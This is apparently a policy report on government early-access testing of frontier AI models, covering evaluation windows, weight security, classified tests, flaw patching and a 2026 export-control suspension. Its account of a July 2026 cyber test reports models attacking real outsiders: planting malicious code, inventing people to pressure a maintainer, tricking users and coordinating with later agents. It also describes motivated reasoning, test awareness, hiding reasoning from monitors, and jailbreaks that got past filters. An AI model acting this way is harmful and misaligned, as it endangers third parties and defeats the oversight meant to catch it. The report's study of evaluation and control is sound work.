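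Charnock and colleagues take their minimum of 20 business days from the EU's Code of Practice, which they read as treating 20 days as appropriate for most, though not necessarily all, evaluations. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, depending on the starting day. The American framework's maximum of 30 days would therefore just meet the standard, unless a public holiday fell on a weekday in a 30-day period with only 20 weekdays, but developers are free to offer less time.

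The main problem with a short window can be too little time to study the results, rather than too few runs. Apollo had only three days with Astra and reported 30,000 runs of a single task, but it lacked time to investigate what it found. In 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one, Astra's reasoning text mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo said that, because of this and the short window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

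AISI also ran out of time to finish testing Astra. It measured the difficulty of the maths problems Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning, using the time people take to solve such problems. The result was 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide its intentions from anyone monitoring its reasoning. But AISI couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it could not say whether the model would get past a monitor.

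Setting up a test takes a fairly fixed amount of time, so lengthening the access window increases testing time by a larger proportion. If setup takes three days, a five-day window leaves two days for testing, while a 21-day window leaves 18. The longer window allows nine times as much testing, though it is only about four times as long. It also gives evaluators time to repair a broken task or follow up a strange result.

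Longer windows require developers to support the evaluators with staff for more time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that early results no longer describe it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers who can't offer more time could partly compensate by providing log-probabilities or more information about the model. Neither would have given AISI time to finish its agent tests. Letting evaluators start on an early training checkpoint would help more, as long as they get the final version for long enough to repeat their main tests.

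## Keeping models, secrets and outsiders safe during tests

Giving evaluators more time and closer access also increases the risks of testing. A developer can lose its weights or trade secrets, and a government can reveal the contents of its classified tests. A model taking a hacking test can also attack people who have nothing to do with the test, as happened at AISI in July 2026.

### Where the test runs

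The worst loss for a developer is the theft of a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could use the model as freely as a published open-weight model.

Trade secrets can leak by accident. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies' models could carry know-how from one company to another. This is a particular concern for CAISI, which has agreements with five competing developers.

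Each side's exposure depends largely on where the model runs.

| Place | Who holds the weights | Who can see the questions | Who can log the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer | Both sides | Both sides |
| Developer's premises | Developer | Both sides, in practice | Mainly the developer |
| Government facility | Government, as a copy | Government | Government |
| Classified environment | Government or a cleared contractor, as a copy | People with security clearance | Government |

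An API is the easiest option for developers to accept because the weights stay on their servers. The simulated networks for a hacking test can still run on the government's machines. The main remaining risk to the developer is that someone misuses an evaluator's account. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each evaluator's role requires, and logs of each evaluator's activity. The drawback for the government is that the developer can record every question evaluators ask. The developer can promise not to keep the questions or train on them, but evaluators can't easily check that it keeps that promise.

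Working on the developer's premises suits material that the company won't send out, such as detailed records of its training data. Other industries routinely handle such visits with document rooms, escorts and staff screening, and some ban wireless connections on visitors' devices. But evaluators have the least control in this arrangement, because the developer owns the machines and can see which files they open.

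If a model is tested in a government facility, the developer has to trust the government's security. CAISI already runs open-weight models on its own cloud servers, but theft is not a concern there because the weights are already public. To run a closed model, the government would need enough specialised chips and perhaps the developer's software for running it efficiently, which may be a trade secret too.

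### Tools that keep both sides' secrets

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that decrypts data only inside itself, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. To use one for a test, the developer and the government would first agree on a program that puts the government's questions to the model and releases only the score. The enclave then produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. After checking the attestation, the developer sends its encrypted weights, the government sends its encrypted questions, and each supplies a key that works only inside the enclave. The test can then run without the developer seeing the questions or the government seeing the weights.

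Both sides have to inspect the program closely beforehand, because a badly written one could release the weights along with the score. They also have to trust the chip's maker.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data it used. For example, a developer could give evaluators a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights and prove that the answers they received came from those weights. If it later proved the same about answers from the released product, evaluators would know that the public was using the model they had tested. At present they mostly have to take the developer's word for this. With this method, the developer still runs the model itself, so it sees the evaluators' questions.

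Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Another limitation of enclaves is that evaluators often need more than a score. In long agent tasks, they have to read the transcript to find cheating by the model and faults in the set-up. If an enclave released only scores, evaluators would miss these problems, but releasing full transcripts would expose the reasoning text that developers want to protect. Enclaves therefore seem better suited to short tests with secret questions than to simulated cyberattacks.

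### Classified questions

A classified question can reveal a secret even if the model can't answer it. If the NSA asked a model to exploit a particular flaw in a military radio, anyone who read the question would learn that the flaw existed and that the NSA knew about it. On a developer's servers, those readers could include engineers without security clearances and anyone who had broken into the company's network. American rules allow only cleared people who need classified information for their work to see it, and only approved systems to handle it, so officials can't send such questions through a company's ordinary API.

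The alternative is to run the model where the test questions are kept. CAISI's May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and Executive Order 14409 added a classified benchmarking process under the NSA. Running a closed model on a classified network normally means putting a copy of its weights there, the step developers have most reason to fear. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* told companies to expect careful negotiation over how weights and trade secrets are handled and who receives them.

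Developers may also learn little from a classified test. Unless some of their staff have clearances, officials can't show them the model's dangerous answers, so a company could be told that its model had crossed a threshold without finding out what to fix.

Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by writing unclassified tests that require the same skills. For instance, they can use a simulated company network to test whether a model can carry out a long attack, which avoids revealing any real target. But this can't show whether the model would defeat a specific classified defence, so evaluators who rely on such substitutes give up much of the advantage of government testing.

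### AISI's test of July 2026

The July test was a routine comparison of two simulated networks, one new and one that AISI already used. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts to solve a hacking challenge, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some approved organisations were already using Mythos 5, so the test came after that model's first release. But AISI says the settings it chose were common in tests of frontier models.

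In 10 of the 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. Mythos 5 also tried to trick real people and other AI systems into running harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

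AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. One member of the public who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

AISI ran the models in a sandbox, a set of isolated machines, and they did not break out of it. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, but AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look solvable only by going beyond its intended scope. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

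The activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch what the models did during the test. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI cut off all users' access to the models later that day and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI also worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted.

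### What the investigations found

After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated for AISI whether Mythos 5 had believed that its targets were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they replayed the attack from just before the model submitted its malicious code, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real.

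With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people.

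Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file meant for an AI coding tool as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such tools too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. This is decent evidence of what they call "motivated reasoning". Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads it may accept the same excuse.

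Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's findings, reports unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic said the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. That offers the public some reassurance, but it doesn't help evaluators who have to switch those safeguards off.

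AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four models did so in 1 per cent or less.

Three of those four were newer Anthropic models, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. A low rate can also prove little, since Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attacked in the 100 scenarios but frequently continued the attack when the researchers replayed the July incident. One likely reason is that the attack was already under way in the replays, while in the scenarios the model had to start it.

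Evaluators can't count on newer models to stay within set limits. AISI (2026) said in its October summary that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. Its cyber tests no longer include internet access by default, and staff now have to justify it. AISI also said it was introducing monitoring that could block actions as they happened, and extra checks that models could solve each task in the intended way.

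These restrictions make tests less realistic, because real attackers can use the whole internet. A simulated internet is safer, but models may detect the simulation. In 89 per cent of the simulated runs, Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the practices apply particularly to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which government evaluators often test. The practices are meant to prevent and manage "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits.

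Organisations should give the agent only the access it needs for a test and use each machine only once where possible. Network traffic should go only to approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. Senior leaders should approve the risk before work begins. Organisations should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, according to a summary of the practices in the National Law Review.

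During the test, organisations should monitor the agent's reasoning and actions, along with the machines and network it uses, and keep the logs where the agent can't access them. They can also plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes outside its limits. If something goes wrong, they should stop the agent, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords or other credentials it has obtained. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should also notify any outsiders affected, meet any legal reporting duties and voluntarily share details with CAISI and the NSA.

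A strict list of approved addresses would probably have stopped most of the July attacks, but only if it had blocked the agents from posting on GitHub. Evaluators may want to let a model download tools from GitHub, so the gateway may have to allow downloads while blocking posts.

Some of the advice conflicts with developers' wish for secrecy. Investigators may need the model's weights, checkpoints and reasoning, which a developer might prefer the government to delete after a test. AISI and Anthropic compromised over the July transcripts by letting a few researchers at each organisation read them in full, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

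In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices focus on AI developers and overlook the organisations their agents attack. The objection is partly unfair, since the practices do call for notifying victims, but they are mainly written for the people running the agents. The piece also criticises the definition of a control incident, which excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. It's unclear how that definition would apply to the later agents in AISI's test, which used instructions left by another agent.

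### Who answers for the harm

The July incident and similar ones at developers have raised questions about liability, as The Record reported. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and the project's users had lost money, those users might have tried to sue AISI, Anthropic or both. To win a negligence claim, they would generally have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused their loss by failing to take reasonable care.

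AISI's own report would help a claim against it, because AISI acknowledges there that the test had open internet access, faulty instructions and no live monitoring. Users could argue that Anthropic had supplied a model prone to such attacks and let AISI turn off the filters. Anthropic could reply that AISI controlled the test, and AISI could say that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Evaluators who run a similar test now would find it much harder to say that. The October practices could also count against them, since the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for reasonable care even though they are voluntary.

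Suing a government adds complications. Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 generally lets people sue the state for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private employer. The American equivalent, the Federal Tort Claims Act, excludes claims based on officials' policy judgements, and the government might argue that a decision to test with internet access was such a judgement. Rules that protect foreign governments from lawsuits could also block claims by victims in another country.

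Responsibility is even harder to assign when a separate company builds the test. Anthropic traced four incidents in its cyber evaluations to tests built by one outside partner. A misconfiguration in those tests had connected Anthropic's models to the internet, and the models carried out the actions involved in the incidents.

A contract can settle in advance whether the developer or the evaluator pays for any losses. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident reporting and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. AISI's detailed terms with developers are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether either side has agreed to cover such losses. A binding promise would only divide the cost between the two, and would not normally stop a victim from suing either.

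## Using early access to prepare defences

Early access also lets officials and companies prepare for a model. They can try it on their own work, learn what it will make easier for attackers, and repair what they can before attackers get a similar model. Preparing requires different work from testing. A test might show that a model can break into a simulated network, but a company that makes hospital software needs to know which flaws the model finds in its product and how to fix them.

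Access for one part of a government doesn't guarantee access for the people who most need to prepare. Axios reported that CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, lacked access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model's capabilities. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Executive Order 14409 later directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models "where appropriate".

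### From a flaw to an installed patch

In the cyber case, the model first searches a program's code and lists suspected flaws. Reviewers try to reproduce each flaw to rule out false alarms, judge how serious the real ones are, and privately report them to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers write and publish a repair, called a patch, which users then install. Ideally, the model's developer releases it to everyone only after these steps are complete.

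Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have fixed wolfSSL, but each device stays vulnerable until it gets the new version. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. By convention, people who find a flaw therefore wait 90 days, or until about 45 days after the patch, whichever comes first, before publishing the details.

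### What Project Glasswing achieved

The largest public trial of this approach is the limited release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

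Within about a month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's result is evidence against his claim, but the comparison wasn't controlled, and both the browser and the amount of searching may have changed.

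Mozilla could act quickly because it makes Firefox. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and repairs there fell far behind. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the public totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects notified | 281 | 680 |
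| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number patched by about 23. The backlog roughly tripled, even though the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled. Not all 4,458 are real flaws that remain unpatched, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check and may have missed some patches in its count. But it had other confirmed flaws that it hadn't yet reported because there weren't enough people to handle them.

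Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slow cases, and the typical time is longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they could keep up.

The model's severity ratings also make the danger look greater than it is. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity also found that maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

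The project showed that finding flaws is no longer the slow part of securing software. Anthropic's initial funding was better suited to finding flaws than to fixing them, with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. Partners can also use the credits to write patches, but a volunteer still has to check each patch and make sure it doesn't break anything.

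### Fitting repairs into the release schedule

Even a fast repair takes up most of the time that early access provides. If maintainers patch a flaw in two weeks and users get the conventional 45 days to install the patch, the process takes 59 days. If the government uses its full 30 days under Executive Order 14409 and trusted partners get the next 30, the public gets the model on day 60. The repair would finish just before release if officials found and reported the flaw on the first day, but about a month after release if a partner found it on its first day of access.

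The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a developer could extend it. But the White House presented the short government window as a way to avoid delay. According to Breaking Defense, David Sacks welcomed the cut from 90 days to 30 because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases". If release dates stay the same, defenders gain time only when developers hand over models earlier.

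Some repairs take longer than 60 days. Researchers using AI models found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and reported them in August 2026. The maintainers worked with OpenAI and outside researchers for two months before publishing a fix in October. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before they became public, and attackers were breaking into systems within days of publication, according to the Hindustan Times opinion article *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*.

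Anthropic said it would release similar models generally once it had much stronger safeguards against misuse. It didn't make their release depend on finishing the patches. That seems sensible, since waiting for every patch could delay release indefinitely, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Defenders can keep patching after the release, as long as the safeguards hold and nobody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a standing programme that gives vetted security teams model versions with fewer restrictions.

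### Choosing the trusted partners

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can instead work with the government to select trusted partners. Their knowledge is complementary, since a developer knows what its model is good at and officials may know which little-known supplier's software runs many of the country's water pumps.

The order gives no selection criteria beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it's unclear who will qualify, or whether foreign governments can. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went first to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), but this doesn't show how officials chose them.

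The choice of partners matters commercially because a bank that gets a model a month early can secure its systems before its competitors, and a security company can build products around it. Because the model is general-purpose, partners may also learn how to use it for work unrelated to defence. But Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continue working with the government.

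Officials could also use selection to reward or punish companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over how the military could use its models. Skadden says developers who stay out of the framework may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status, which makes taking part somewhat less voluntary.

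### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

If many companies scan the same software, maintainers may get the same report many times. The order therefore created a clearinghouse to coordinate the scanning, check the results, and help decide which flaws to fix first. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

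According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards then become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate with software makers.

Removing duplicates is useful, since Anthropic lowered its own totals in November after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. Sorting reports also doesn't supply the programmers to write patches. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though the programme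 could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun receiving reports, but gave no figures for flaws received or fixed. It also didn't name the participating companies or explain how it ranks flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

Companies may hesitate to contribute, since a list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to spies and criminals and the administration hadn't explained how it would protect the data. Banks also worry because the Treasury had promised to keep their scan results private and away from regulators, but the clearinghouse shares findings across government, as American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* reports. As of July, the main legal protections for sharing such information were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

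### Would this work for biology?

Anthropic expects models to help both attackers and defenders in many fields besides cybersecurity. Biology may be one of them, but biological defences take much longer to build. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States first authorised vaccines about 11 months later. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. A head start of 30 or 60 days is very short by comparison.

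Searching for weaknesses is also less useful in biology than in software. When a model finds a software flaw, the maintainers know which code to fix and can easily distribute the fix to every user. But a description of a more dangerous pathogen doesn't provide a vaccine, and it could help an attacker. Defenders would also have to guess which of many possible pathogens someone might make.

Some biological defences resemble software. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. If evaluators used a new model to find sequences that the screening misses, the companies might be able to update their screening within weeks. For vaccines and treatments, it would make more sense to give vetted researchers access for years while keeping strong safeguards on the public version. Evaluators could use the period before release mainly to check those safeguards.

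### When the tester also wants to use the model

The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, and it also spies on foreign networks. It was using Mythos Preview in April even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, called Anthropic a risk. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working there to adapt and support it.

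Suppose an NSA team uses an unreleased model to find a flaw in a router model that American hospitals and a foreign ministry both use. Telling the manufacturer would protect the hospitals, but it would also close a way into the ministry's network. The US government weighs such choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which lets agencies keep some flaws secret. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require officials to send Gold Eagle the flaws they find during early access.

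The agency's interests could also affect its judgement of the model. It might want to delay a release to keep a capability to itself for longer, or play down a danger to protect a tool it relies on. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, but the benchmark and its results are classified, so outsiders would probably not find out. Hickok, in Tech Policy Press, objects to giving an intelligence agency this role for similar reasons.

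The main argument for the arrangement is that these agencies have the expertise. People who break into well-defended networks for a living can judge what a model adds better than people who have only seen simulations. An agency that used Mythos Preview in real operations might learn whether the model can successfully attack a well-defended network, which AISI's simulations couldn't show. A separate organisation would need years to recruit enough people with the same skills and security clearances. This is a good argument for involving the NSA, but it doesn't show that the NSA should make the final decision.

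One remedy is to separate the testers from the users. CAISI could run the evaluations and interpret the results, while NSA specialists supply classified questions and advice. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing work, so this wouldn't require starting again. Britain is closer to this arrangement, since AISI has no spying operations. Flaws found during early access could be reported to the software's maker by default, with a body outside the NSA deciding on exceptions.

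Publishing the selection criteria would help reduce favouritism. De Mooy argues in Tech Policy Press that the government should have a public rule for which models are covered, and should state what evidence it needs and how it decides. It could also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Anthropic has partly done this. It requires new partners to meet its security standards, and estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A published rule could also require partners to be able to repair the software they scan, because patching has fallen far behind. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work, which could reduce both the developer's and the government's influence over who gets access.

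Any list of organisations given access in advance will leave out some that later need help. The coding-tool company OpenCode was under attack for 48 hours in October 2026 when the models it was using to defend itself began refusing to help. During the attack, OpenAI happened to approve an application for less restricted access that OpenCode had submitted earlier. Mint's opinion article *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity* proposes giving organisations under attack temporary, monitored access to models without these restrictions, for example for 72 hours. CISA could verify many of them quickly, because nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service. The article also predicts that the criminal penalty for lying to a federal agency would deter impostors, but the penalty would probably do little to deter hackers abroad.

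## From test results to release decisions

In the United States and Britain, no published rule links a test result to a release decision. Evaluators tell the developer what they found, and the developer or other officials decide how to respond. The possible responses, from weakest to strongest, are private advice, a repaired safeguard, a public report, a staged release, a delay and a block. As far as the public knows, the American government kept to the weaker responses until June 2026. That month it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold one back.

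### Advice, repairs and public reports

Private advice is probably the most common response, though outsiders rarely hear of it. Evaluators might tell a developer that a filter misses requests written in a certain format, and leave the developer to decide whether that matters. This is quick and doesn't alert attackers to the weakness, but the developer can ignore the advice without outsiders knowing.

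Developers sometimes fix the weaknesses that government testers report. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and AISI had reported to them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates a computer for its user, and CAISI found flaws that could have let an attacker take over the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI and AISI also found several ways around the filters that Anthropic used to block dangerous questions. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards because fixing a single flaw would have left similar ones in place. The companies chose which examples to publish, so the examples don't show how often developers ignore advice.

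A public report reaches organizations that can't test a model themselves, such as a hospital choosing software or a government without its own institute. It can also embarrass a developer that ignored private advice, if the evaluators can publish without its consent. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so the public now depends mainly on AISI's reports and the developers' system cards.

The stronger responses change who can use the model. In a staged release, selected customers get it first. A delay keeps it from everyone outside the company until later. A block forbids release altogether, or forces the developer to withdraw a model that people are already using.

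### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't break down the hours by tester, so the government's share could be small.

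Amazon researchers then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In an earlier statement, Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read a specific program's code and fix any flaws in it.

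At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without an export licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, because American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

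The department never published the letter. According to National Law Review, officials reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules meant to keep technology from foreign military-intelligence users. Protect Democracy says that nobody had used this authority to control access to an AI model before. Tech Policy Press points out that export rules cover separate transfers of an identifiable item between parties, whereas a model behind an API is a service that people anywhere can use at any time.

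Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. Officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, and the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if a single one justified a recall, frontier developers could release almost no models.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's main evidence against the order was a comparison with less capable models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. If this is right, the suspension took very little away from attackers, who could have used a Chinese model that the order didn't cover.

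Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) objects that the government offered no report of an expert-led evaluation to justify the order.

Officials could reasonably reply that on 12 June nobody knew how far the bypass went. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so a wider bypass of those safeguards could have been very dangerous. This would justify a pause of a few days while CAISI investigated. It is a weaker justification for the 18 days the controls lasted, though part of that time was spent building a fix.

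The repair was a new filter, which Anthropic worked on with the government. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If this is correct, the government's own evaluators thought highly even of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

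A 99 per cent block rate offers less protection than it seems to if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). But repeated attempts could alert Anthropic's monitoring, and the company says that whatever still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new filter also blocks more of the harmless requests that Fable 5's customers make during ordinary programming.

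Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it.

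The Amazon technique would apparently have scored low for added capability and for breadth. But it might have scored high for ease of discovery, because asking a model to find and fix flaws takes no special skill. Anthropic's outline doesn't include a method for combining the four scores, and companies that want to keep their models on sale have a reason to prefer a lenient scale. A government could still use the same four criteria and set its own cut-off.

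### Partial restoration and the GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export or transfer Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

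When the controls ended, Anthropic also announced new commitments to the government. It promised officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide computing power for their tests. Some of this continued earlier work, and there is no public evidence that officials demanded it in return for lifting the controls, although a company whose best products are off the market is in a poor position to refuse such a demand.

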